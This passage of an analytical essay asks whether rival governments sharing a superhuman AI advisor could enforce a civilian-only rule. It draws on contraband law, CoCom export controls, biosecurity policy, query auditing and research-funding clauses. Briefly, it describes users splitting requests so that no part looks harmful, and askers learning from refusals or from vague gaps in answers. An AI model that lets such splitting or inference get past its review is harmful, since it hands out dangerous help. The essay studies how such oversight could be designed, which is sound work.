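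Most civilian advice belongs in the same category as the grain. Even luxuries are less harmless than Grotius thought. He relied on the Roman philosopher Seneca, who would send a tyrant marble and pleasure boats, but not money, soldiers or warships. But if the tyrant was going to buy marble anyway, the gift frees money he can use to hire more guards. Economists who study foreign aid worry about the same substitution, in which a donor pays for a hospital and the government moves its own hospital money to the army. If the advisor found a much cheaper way to supply 50,000 people after an earthquake, a government could move the money it saved to the army just as easily.

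How much this matters depends on what the government would have done without the help. If a tyrant would never have bought marble, Seneca's gift of marble saves him no money and is as harmless as Seneca supposed.

### Contraband in the First World War

The main naval powers turned these classes into lists in their *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually called the London Declaration. The lists set out which goods a navy could seize as contraband when neutrals carried them to an enemy.

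| Class | Examples | When a navy could seize the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Arms, armour plate, warships, explosives made for war | On the way to enemy territory or forces |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, money, clothing, railway equipment | On the way to the enemy's armed forces or a government department |
| Free list | Raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, farm fertilisers such as nitrates | Never as contraband |

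For conditional contraband, the Declaration set presumptions about who would use the goods. A court would presume a hostile destination if the cargo was addressed to enemy authorities, to a contractor known to supply them, or to a fortified place. Otherwise it would presume an innocent destination. Either side could try to disprove the presumption. A reviewer at the shared advisor could treat the question about wheat the same way, allowing it unless the ministry asking was known to feed the army.

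Britain had not ratified the Declaration when war began in 1914. Britain and France adopted its rules with modifications but rejected its lists, according to an official statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*. The free list soon shrank. In a Commons debate of March 1916, recorded in Hansard (1916), one speaker listed iron ore, rubber and hides among the goods the government had made contraband contrary to the Declaration. Cotton, which manufacturers needed for the propellant in shells, became absolute contraband in August 1915. By then the Allies were stopping all goods they could prove were going to or coming from Germany.

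In April 1916 Britain gave up the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband and issued a single alphabetical list of several hundred articles. Other governments followed, according to *Prize law during the world war*, a legal study of wartime captures. The British Foreign Office said it treated the classes alike because so many German civilians were helping the war effort, directly or indirectly, that nobody could separate them from the armed forces. It also said the German government had taken control of nearly everything on the conditional list, so any cargo of food was available to that government.

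Both reasons support the second premise, but they apply to a country in total war. A government that has requisitioned the harvest can send it to the front, whereas in peacetime most wheat goes to bakers. The Foreign Office was also an interested party, because Britain was a belligerent with the world's largest navy. *Contraband of War*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, observes that belligerents try to lengthen the contraband list while neutrals try to keep it short.

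The idea of a dual-use good was still clear enough for judges to apply. As late as 1918, the British judge Lord Parker held that cattle fodder was only conditional contraband, which a court could not condemn unless it was meant for the enemy's government or forces. But the war had ended the assumption that most such goods would reach civilians.

### Two ways to run an embargo

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan were not at open war with the Soviet bloc, but from 1949 to 1994 they used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep sensitive technology from it. They could aim for a strategic embargo, which would stop only goods with a fairly direct military use, or for economic warfare, which would weaken the whole economy that supported Soviet military power.

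The strategic embargo resembles a civilian-only rule, and anyone who accepts the second premise has a reason to prefer economic warfare. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how CoCom's members mostly tried to keep to the narrower aim, treating the Soviet economy and military as separate, because they wanted to disturb trade as little as possible. When fear of the Soviet Union rose, as it did at the start of the Korean War and after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to undermine the Soviet "war economy" as well. In the invasion of Afghanistan, for example, some Soviet units used trucks from a plant with Western equipment that officials had earlier considered non-strategic.

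During the 1970s, American attention shifted from products to the knowledge behind them, which is closer to what the advisor would supply. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that officials should control design and manufacturing know-how. It also held that widespread computer use, even in ordinary commerce, merited control because it would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The same reasoning would make good schools a strategic asset. Lind and Mastanduno note that officials could often tell a product's military buyers from its civilian ones, but that the distinction became less clear once they were controlling know-how that both would use.

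CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. Discipline weakened as tensions eased in the 1970s, and members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. In one case the United States let an American company sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

A breach of export controls discovered in the 1980s is relevant to the sample question about a submarine's pump. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make quieter propellers, and NATO found the submarines much harder to track. A milling machine is a means of production with many civilian uses, but in this case it led to a military advantage in only a few steps.

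Estimates of the embargo's effect are modest. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control work judged in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union may have lagged mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it acquired.

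The members of a shared advisor could not copy the broader policy, because economic warfare aims to keep a rival poor and they would have set up the advisor partly to make one another richer. Barring every answer that helped a rival's economy would leave them little to share.

### What money can buy

Political scientists call an advantage fungible if its owner can easily turn it into another kind. Money is the standard example, because it buys almost anything. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin argued that political power has no equivalent of money. A resource that helps a state get its way on one matter may be useless on another. Nuclear bombers, for example, won't win a dispute over fishing quotas. Robert Art replied in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that military power is more versatile than Baldwin claimed. American protection of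 Western Europe during the Cold War, for instance, helped the Western economies open up to one another.

This dispute is mainly about what an army can get for a state, while the second premise is about turning wealth into armies, so the dispute weakens the premise less than one might expect. Baldwin and Art disagreed much less about what wealth can do. Baldwin used money as his model of a fungible resource, and Art ranked wealth as more versatile than military force.

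Baldwin's caution applies better to knowledge. A proof in number theory may have no military use, or be useful only to code-breakers. A vaccine protects soldiers as well as children, but it doesn't help a government build better tanks. So the second premise is strong for economic advice, but its strength for scientific advice depends on the subject.

Even wealth can buy warships only if somebody can build them. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, become military power. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and yield their main benefits only after people change other things to suit them. Ding and Dafoe argue that these technologies strengthen armed forces through many small applications and more productive factories, and that most of the effect comes late.

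The test case is electricity. Industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after factory owners had rearranged their buildings around separate electric motors. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar became important only in the Second World War, about fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888.

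That is good evidence that conversion can take decades, but the same history includes a much faster conversion. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Building an electrified industrial economy was slow, but once a country had one, its government could turn the factories to war production within a few years. A rival that watched only the military budget would underestimate a member that had used the advisor to modernise its industry while keeping a small army.

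In 2021, Ding and Dafoe suggested that AI's full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s if it followed electricity's timetable. Progress since then makes that timetable look too slow. A superhuman advisor could also shorten the delay. Much of electricity's delay came from the need for further inventions and better ways to organise factories, and a government could ask the advisor about both without mentioning its armed forces. The government would still have to put up buildings and train electricians.

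### The same answer in two countries

Members could try to make the third premise false by sharing every answer with all members. That works in the treasure hunt described earlier, where the players differ only in what they know, but countries also differ in what they can do with the knowledge.

Russia shows how large that difference can be. Its navy jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, before almost anyone else had done so, and its armed forces paid for electrical research and sent people abroad to study. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, Russian armies with little signalling equipment sent messages that the Germans could read, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe find that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. This makes it less likely that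 the Russian forces were simply backward or badly organised, although the comparison covers only one pair of countries.

An answer about turbine alloys would likewise be more useful to a member that already had foundries and test laboratories. Equal access would still narrow the gap by removing the part that comes from secrecy.

Joanne Gowa has argued that governments already worry about gains of this kind when they trade. Trade makes both countries richer, and each can spend some of the new income on its army. Merchants ignore that effect on security, but their governments have reason to consider it. Governments should therefore favour trade with allies, whose added strength is welcome, over trade with likely enemies.

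In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this on trade between pairs of major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical method that predicts trade from factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Allied pairs traded more than the model predicted, and the difference was large and statistically significant. It was larger when two superpowers dominated world politics than when there were several great powers. Gowa and Mansfield had expected this, because an ally in a two-sided world has fewer chances to change sides and take its new wealth with it.

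Later work has weakened the finding. PoliSciData's *Contrasting Theories* summarises a gravity-model study of the major powers from 1907 to 1990, in which shared interests and shared democracy were associated with more trade but alliances did not have the expected effect. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, called earlier results inconsistent and tried to explain the inconsistency by the type of alliance. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because countries that like each other may both sign treaties and trade more without any government worrying about armies. These studies leave it uncertain how much governments act on the fear behind the third premise, but they do not show that the fear is mistaken.

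In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell used a model of two states that first trade and may then fight to ask when a government should mind that its partner gains more. Neither state wants to be ahead for its own sake. But if fighting would bring only small losses, the state that gained more from trade can use its lead to attack, so the other will refuse a deal that would have made it richer. Both can accept unequal gains if the losses would be large enough that attacking isn't worthwhile even with a lead.

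In Powell's model, two nuclear-armed members could probably tolerate a budget gap of a third, because neither could attack the other without suffering unbearable damage. The same gap might be intolerable for two neighbours with tanks and an open border. The civilian-only rule also has a use in this model that is missing from the original argument. If the advisor told one member where the other's missile submarines were, an attack might seem far less dangerous to the attacker, and every difference in economic growth would start to matter. The rule would block that question, making it safer for rivals to go on answering each other's questions about tax.

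### The price of a river

Economic advice can make every member richer, but some diplomatic advice only moves money from one member to another. Suppose an upstream state would release extra water every summer for any payment above 40, and a downstream state would pay up to 100 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain 60. Without advice they settle on 70, so each gains 30.

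Now the downstream government asks the advisor for the best opening offer. The advisor works out from published budgets and earlier deals that the upstream state would accept anything just above 40. The downstream government offers 45 and refuses to move. If the upstream state accepts, the downstream state gains 55 and the upstream state gains 5. The advice has moved 25 from one member to the other without creating any new wealth. This opens a gap of 50 between them, twice what an economic reform that earned the downstream state 25 would have opened.

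Little of that would reach the navy. With military spending at 3% of income, the extra 25 adds 0.75 to the military budget. Diplomatic advice has a more direct military effect when the subject of the negotiation is already useful to an army. A foreign ministry might ask how to persuade an island's government to lease it a harbour for fishing boats, and warships could later use the same harbour. It might also ask how to keep a neighbour out of a rival's alliance. Neither case requires turning money into weapons, so doubts about fungibility don't help defend the rule.

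Giving both states on the river the same help might leave neither with an advantage, or it might reveal each side's limit to the other and deadlock the talks. It would be better for the two governments to ask one question together and read the same answer. The advisor could then look for an agreement that increases their combined gain, perhaps a timetable of water releases that also suits the upstream state's power stations. If the total rose from 60 to 80 and they split it evenly, each would gain 40 instead of 30. Outsiders could still lose, for example if the two states used their agreement to put pressure on a third country further downstream.

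A civilian-only rule would also block some diplomatic advice that could reduce military power. A strict reviewer would allow the question about the harbour but would have to refuse two rivals that wanted help with a treaty to reduce their missiles, because missiles are a military subject.

### Slow gains and sudden ones

The three premises are true often enough to support the conclusion that a rule against military questions would not prevent military advantage. But the same argument counts against trading with rivals and admitting their students to one's universities. Governments allow a good deal of both, presumably because they think the benefits outweigh military harm that is slow and uncertain.

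The best reason for treating the two kinds of advice differently is that economic advice adds to military power slowly. In the growth example, the budgets after one year are 31.5 and 30.6, a gap of 3%. After five years they are 38.3 and 33.1. A rival can see this in trade figures and new shipyards, and it has time to respond. To match a budget of 48.9 in the tenth year, the poorer country would have to raise its defence spending from 3% of its economy to 4%. It would have no such warning if the other country's submarines suddenly became quieter.

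The poorer country's response costs money, and the richer country can always respond in turn. If the richer country also went up to 4%, its budget would be 65.2, and the poorer country would have to spend more than 5% to keep level. Tax advice could therefore start an arms race between two members. The poorer country would know what was happening, but it would still have to spend just as much to keep up.

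CoCom is some evidence that governments will go to a lot of trouble just to slow a rival down. Its members kept it going for 45 years, for a lead that its own officials put at a few years in electronics. By that standard, a rule that blocked only the fast routes to military advantage could be worth having, provided the slow ones stayed slow. If a government asked the advisor how to double the output of its shipyards in two years, the question would be industrial, and its rivals would have two years to prepare.

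Members that wanted more than delay would have to address the third premise. They could share all economic answers and compensate the members least able to use them, with money or help training engineers. Either would narrow the gap in the growth example without requiring a reviewer to decide whether a tax reform was military.

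## Judging a question by the consequences of its answer

If members mainly fear the fast routes to military advantage, they could write the rule in terms of advantage and drop the word "military". Reviewers would estimate how far an answer would shift the balance of power between members and refuse the question if the shift was too large.

### What the test needs

Under this consequence test, reviewers refuse a question when

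E(M | answer) − E(M | refusal) > θ

M is the asker's military advantage over the other members on some agreed future date. E is the expected value of M, which is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. θ is the largest change the members will tolerate.

The subject of the question doesn't matter. A question about the torpedoes of 1914 would pass because the answer no longer helps any navy, while a question in pure mathematics might fail.

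Under the consequence test, the asker's intention doesn't matter either. Philosophers distinguish the effects a person intends, as her goal or as a means to it, from those she only foresees. A dentist foresees pain without intending it. A transport ministry that wants quieter ferries may foresee that the navy will copy the pump, without wanting it to. The ministry's question would pass a purpose test, but the navy's gain still counts under the consequence test.

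To apply the formula, members would have to agree on a measure of advantage. A quieter pump adds nothing to a military budget, so a measure based on budgets would not count it. The chance of winning a war is closer to what governments care about, but nobody can observe it.

They would also need a baseline for what would happen without the answer. If the navy's own engineers would have solved the problem in two years, the answer gives the navy a two-year lead rather than a permanent one. They would need to set a time horizon too, because the tax reform that slowly widened the gap between two military budgets could pass on a short horizon and fail on a long one. Someone would also have to supply the forecasts.

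Small probabilities make the forecasts hard to defend. Suppose the answer about the pump would certainly add 3 units of advantage, while the proof of the number theory conjecture has one chance in 1,000 of letting the asker read its rivals' secret messages, which would add 10,000 units. The proof's expected effect is then 10 units. With a threshold of 5, reviewers would release the pump answer and withhold the proof, although the proof is almost certainly harmless. If they put the chance at one in 10,000, the expected effect falls to 1 and the proof passes. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle which probability is right.

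### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we have no idea what most of our actions will lead to in the long run. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Doing so slightly delays other people on their way home, which affects which children some of them conceive. Everything those children do is then partly a result of helping her.

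These distant effects don't all cancel out, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. With 100 times as many effects, the typical total is about ten times as large. In *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences*, Elgin (2015) works out a case in which one act looks better than another by 10 units on its foreseeable effects. If there are 1,000 unforeseen effects, the act that looked worse has a more than 40% chance of turning out better.

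The usual reply is that only foreseeable effects should count, and Greaves gives a good reason for it. For every way that advice on wheat could lead to the birth of a brilliant general, there is an equally plausible way that refusing the advice could. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

Lenman had objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour any of them. In its general form the principle leads to contradictions. It gives a book about to come off a shelf a one-half probability of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one if they are all the colours the book could be. Greaves concedes this but points out that everyone needs some version of the principle, since the statistics of medical trials depend on one.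 Elgin's figure doesn't weaken the consequence test much either, because the test is about expected change. Members would have to accept that some correctly released answers will turn out badly.

Greaves thinks a different kind of ignorance is more serious, and calls it complex cluelessness. It arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Wheat is an example of this too. Better harvests would help a country withstand a blockade, which would make war less frightening for its government, but they would also remove a reason to seize a neighbour's farmland. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

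Greaves tentatively explores representing such ignorance with a set of reasonable probability estimates instead of one. Suppose reasonable estimates of the wheat answer's effect run from −4 to +6, and the threshold is 5. A rule that refuses a question only if every estimate exceeds the threshold would allow the wheat question, while a rule that refuses a question if any estimate exceeds it would not. Greaves allows that a person in this position might settle on one estimate and act on it. A single government could do that, but rival governments have good reason to settle on different estimates.

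### "Reasonably anticipated"

American rules on biological research have dealt with long chains of consequences for two decades. In 2004 the US National Research Council report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* proposed that scientists review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before doing them. The new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) helped turn this proposal into a definition of dual-use research of concern.

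ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* gives the definition from the 2012 federal policy, which covered research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge that somebody could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Under this definition, experts must expect the research to produce the knowledge, and the knowledge must be directly usable for harm.

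The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) made both parts more precise. For misuse, it changed "directly" to "with no, or only minor, modification". An outcome was reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". These experts did not need to be confident, but technically possible outcomes did not count if they were highly unlikely.

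Both devices would help the advisor's reviewers. Excluding highly unlikely outcomes would remove the case of the brilliant general, and limiting the number of steps would remove the case of the tax reform without anyone having to choose a time horizon. But "minor modification" means less when the asker can go back to the advisor for help making it.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order that led to its replacement. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens and towards the potential consequences of the research.

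The policy bars federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. A project can therefore be ineligible because of its aim, its result or a forecast of its result. The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines "has the potential" by repeating the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" word for word.

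For a doubtful project, the lead scientist attests in writing whether the work falls under the policy, and a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks. A single outside panel for the whole government then has about 90 days to advise whether the work can go ahead. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists attested that their work was not covered. Members of a shared advisor could copy that audit, since otherwise nobody would recheck questions that had passed.

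A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and failing to recognise such a result can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding. This safeguard depends on being able to stop an experiment partway, so it would not work for the advisor, whose answers cannot be taken back once given.

The American policy also requires officials to weigh harm against benefits such as new medicines, but the formula for the consequence test has no term for benefits. An answer about a vaccine that would save a million lives would therefore fail if it raised the asker's advantage slightly above the threshold. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that even the American rules will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. It is too early to know whether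 they will, because the policy gave agencies until January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

### Eighteen experts and two papers

In the autumn of 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish. Both reported laboratory work on whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. The board advised the journals to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. It reversed that recommendation the following March, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

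By then the authors had revised and clarified their papers, and the board had seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish one paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the other's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections.

The split was over the likely harms and benefits of the second paper's data. The majority found the data "not immediately enabling", meaning that they would not soon help anyone to do harm, but the minority found them "immediately and directly enabling". The majority expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought those officials were not yet equipped to use the results and might be distracted by them.

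Two of the eighteen voters picked at random had only a 53% chance of agreeing on the second paper. The board's members were experts advising one government, they shared the aim of preventing an epidemic, and they had two days to decide, with the authors in the room. Panels drawn from rival states would have the expertise but none of the other advantages.

The board was reasonable to change its advice when it got better information, and the unanimous vote shows that experts can agree on a consequence. But the change was possible because the board had advised caution first and could still recommend publication four months later. If it had recommended publication first, new evidence of danger would have come too late.

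### A proof that breaks codes

In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory. Much of the encryption that now protects military and commercial messages depends on hard problems in number theory, so a new theorem might help an intelligence agency more than a new aircraft would.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its AI models. One significantly weakened a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

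On 5 December, Anthropic and another American AI company, OpenAI, announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. This time the companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

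The subject and the stated intention, to find weaknesses before attackers did, were the same in July and December. The companies judged the findings by their likely consequences, which differed, and so treated them differently. A test based on subject or purpose would not have distinguished the two cases.

Forecasting the consequences was still difficult. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a reviewer would have to turn them into one number.

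VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had also asked the companies to pause the work itself, partly because officials feared China might steal the results. He was not sure all of them had complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking as Top Labs Pause Crypto*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work, and that the NSA was considering limiting commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

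In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The dispute is about the baseline, meaning what adversaries would discover without that research. If a rival would find the weakness next year anyway, withholding it gains defenders a year at most, and stopping the research might leave them without warning.

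The danger of an answer also depends on when it is released. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has switched, the same mathematics will be much less useful to a spy, although old recorded messages may still be readable. Members of a shared advisor could therefore hold back a dangerous proof for a few years and then release it, which for mathematics may be better than refusing to answer.

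### Why reviewers cannot judge questions one at a time

Suppose a submarine's pump, gearbox and propeller each make a third of its noise, and an enemy can hear it from 10 km away. The advisor gives three answers, each of which would remove 99% of the noise from a different part. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, any one answer alone would reduce the distance to about 8.2 km, and all three together would reduce it to 1 km.

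If the threshold were a reduction of 3 km, reviewers who compared each answer with the original submarine would pass all three. If they took earlier answers into account, they would pass the first two, which bring the distance down to about 5.8 km, and refuse the third. The navy would then have only one problem left to solve on its own. The right baseline is therefore everything the asker already knows, including what it learned from other members and from its own laboratories.

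Secrecy law addresses the same problem. *Compilation*, a section of NASA's security regulations, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that merits secrecy and that no single fact reveals. The section applies general rules from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A reviewer would similarly have to search the whole log for questions that are dangerous in combination. Users of today's AI systems also sometimes split up a request so that no part looks harmful.

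Computer scientists have studied this as query auditing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe a database of private values that people query for totals or averages. An auditor must decide whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal something private. An offline auditor looks for leaks after the answers are given, while an online auditor has to decide before each answer, as the advisor's reviewers would.

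An online auditor can leak secrets by refusing to answer. Suppose a database records whether each of three bases has missiles, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The values are 1, 1 and 0. The auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal the value for a single base.

An official asks how many of the first two bases have missiles. The auditor refuses because the true answer, 2, would reveal both values. The auditor would have given an answer of 1, since the official still couldn't tell which base had the missiles. The official can therefore infer from the refusal that either both bases have missiles or neither does. He then asks for the total over all three bases. The auditor answers 2 because that total fits three different arrangements. But the refusal has already ruled out two of them, so the official now knows that the first two bases have missiles and the third doesn't.

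The remedy is for the auditor to decide without looking at the true values. Some possible answers to the first question would reveal a secret, so the auditor always refuses it. The official learns nothing from the refusal because he could have predicted it. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim called this simulatable auditing in 2005. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the true answer is harmless.

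Members applying the consequence test would face the same dilemma. If reviewers refuse the number theory question only when the proof would break a code, the asker can infer from a refusal that such a proof exists and is worth looking for. Reviewers could avoid this only by refusing every question of that kind, including the great majority whose answers would harm nobody.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

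For years, developers mostly trained chatbots to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer fully or refuse. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* described a less drastic alternative to refusal. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to be as helpful as possible within limits on what the answer may contain. It reported that this made answers to dual-use requests safer and more useful, and the remaining failures less severe.

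The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in December 2026 likewise concern the help a model gives. They are meant to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so a model could still teach how that cryptography works.

In the pump case, this approach would let the advisor explain in general how engineers reduce vibration without giving a finished design for use at great depth. Reviewers would have more choices than yes or no, and would rely less on the asker's stated motives.

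The developers' method of leaving out the hard steps may stop an amateur who wants to hurt people, but a navy employs engineers who can work those steps out. The gaps might also be informative, as refusals are, because an answer that becomes vague at one point shows the reader where the valuable part is.

### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose members send 10,000 questions a year, and 1% of them would give the asker too much military advantage. The reviewers, or a program working for them, correctly judge 95% of these questions and 95% of the rest.

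| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions over the threshold | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 questions under it | 495 | 9,405 |

The reviewers catch 95 of the 100 dangerous questions, but they also refuse 495 harmless ones. Only 16% of the 590 refusals are justified, so a government that protested every refusal would be right about five times out of six.

A second panel could recheck the 590 refusals and overturn those it disagreed with. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first panel's, about 25 wrongful refusals would remain instead of 495. But it would also release about five dangerous questions that the first panel had caught, doubling the number missed. In practice, the same difficult questions would confuse both panels, so the second would correct fewer of the wrongful refusals.

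The count of five missed questions is also optimistic, because governments choose what to ask. A ministry that wanted help with a submarine could study which questions had passed and word its own like them.

Even the 95% figure is hard to interpret, because members would have to measure accuracy by comparing verdicts with what happened. For a released answer, that might take ten years, and members would still be unsure how much of a country's new strength came from the answer. They could never check a refusal this way, because the consequences of releasing the answer would never occur.

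### The best forecaster is the machine itself

The American standard depends on what human experts would anticipate. But people would consult the advisor because it can foresee things they can't, so its most valuable answers are the ones whose effects they are least able to predict. The obvious solution is to have the advisor forecast each answer's effects before releasing it. Similarly, the Scientist AI design described earlier includes code that withholds an answer if the predicted harm from releasing it is too high.

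Members would then depend on the machine they were trying to regulate. If it underestimated the effects of its answers on naval strategy, that mistake would affect every verdict on the subject. Members could check its forecasts for released answers against later events, starting with the short-term forecasts. A good record over several years would be some reassurance, but it would provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for withheld answers.

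Announcing a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the pump answer would give the asker an advantage of 6 if rivals did nothing, and 4 if they bought better sonar. The threshold is 5, and the rivals buy sonar only if the advisor announces a figure above it. If the advisor announces 4, the answer is released, the rivals do nothing, and the true figure is 6. If it announces 6 and members release the answer anyway, the rivals buy sonar and the true figure is 4, so announcing either figure makes it wrong.

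Members could avoid this by keeping the forecasts secret, but then a government whose question was rejected would have to accept the decision without being told why. If the government demanded reasons, the advisor would have to explain how the answer would have made that government's submarines harder to find, which is military advice.

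## Civilian-only clauses in research funding and AI rules

Several institutions already restrict research or AI to civilian purposes. They mostly do this by considering what a project is for or what kind of work an organisation does, without forecasting what each result will lead to.

### A laboratory that has to publish

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the plainest wording. Under Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The clause dates from the original 1953 convention, reproduced in FCDO (1960), and was unchanged when Uradni list (2025), Slovenia's official gazette, printed the text for Slovenia's ratification.

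CERN's council, in which every member state has a vote, approves the research programme and judges whether it is civilian mainly from the programme itself. A proposal to collide protons describes the equipment and the measurements, so delegates don't have to work out anybody's motives. They also don't have to track how others use the results, because the clause covers only CERN's own work. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and armies' daily use of it doesn't break the convention.

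CERN's duty to publish its results may matter more than its ban on military work. A government gains little lead from a result that its rivals can read on the same day, and any project that CERN kept permanently secret would breach its convention, whatever the project's purpose. Members of a shared advisor could copy this duty by publishing every answer. That would suit the questions about wheat and vaccines, but it would also give every navy the answer about the quieter pump.

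CERN's founders could also choose a subject that armies did not need. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who helped set up the laboratory, recalls that scientists wanted large equipment and statesmen wanted "domains of common interest" where countries could work together (Kowarski, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*). Some early proposals included a shared nuclear reactor, which would have been much closer to work on bombs and submarines, but the founders settled on high-energy particles in the 1953 convention. Governments that set up an advisor to answer questions on any subject could not avoid militarily useful subjects in this way.

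Military interest overlapped with CERN's work once, in the 1980s. The US Air Force paid for studies of antimatter as a rocket fuel while physicists at CERN were learning to make and trap antiprotons. The physicist André Gsponer warned that this work could help weapons designers. But CERN made far too few antiprotons for an engine or a bomb, so its member states never had to choose between the clause and something their armies badly wanted.

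### What Horizon Europe's reviewers look at

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds many fields besides particle physics. Its founding regulation requires funded research to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications".

The European Commission's guidance applies the civilian-only clause to a project's objectives, not its possible uses. A project with a military aim cannot get a grant, but a project with civilian aims can, even if an army could also use its results or a military partner takes part. Applicants describe their project's aims in the proposal, and reviewers judge that description before any money is paid.

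Under this test, a consortium could get a grant to develop a heat-resistant alloy for airliners, even though the alloy would work equally well in a fighter. If the same consortium proposed the same experiments for a fighter engine, it would not get the grant. Reviewers can apply the rule quickly because they only have to read the proposal, but an applicant can satisfy it by not mentioning the military use.

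The EU could tolerate that weakness because it wasn't trying to keep knowledge from its members' armies. It pays for defence research separately, through the European Defence Fund, and the civil clause mainly determines which budget a project belongs to. Rivals sharing an advisor would need the same wording to keep knowledge from their armies, which is much harder.

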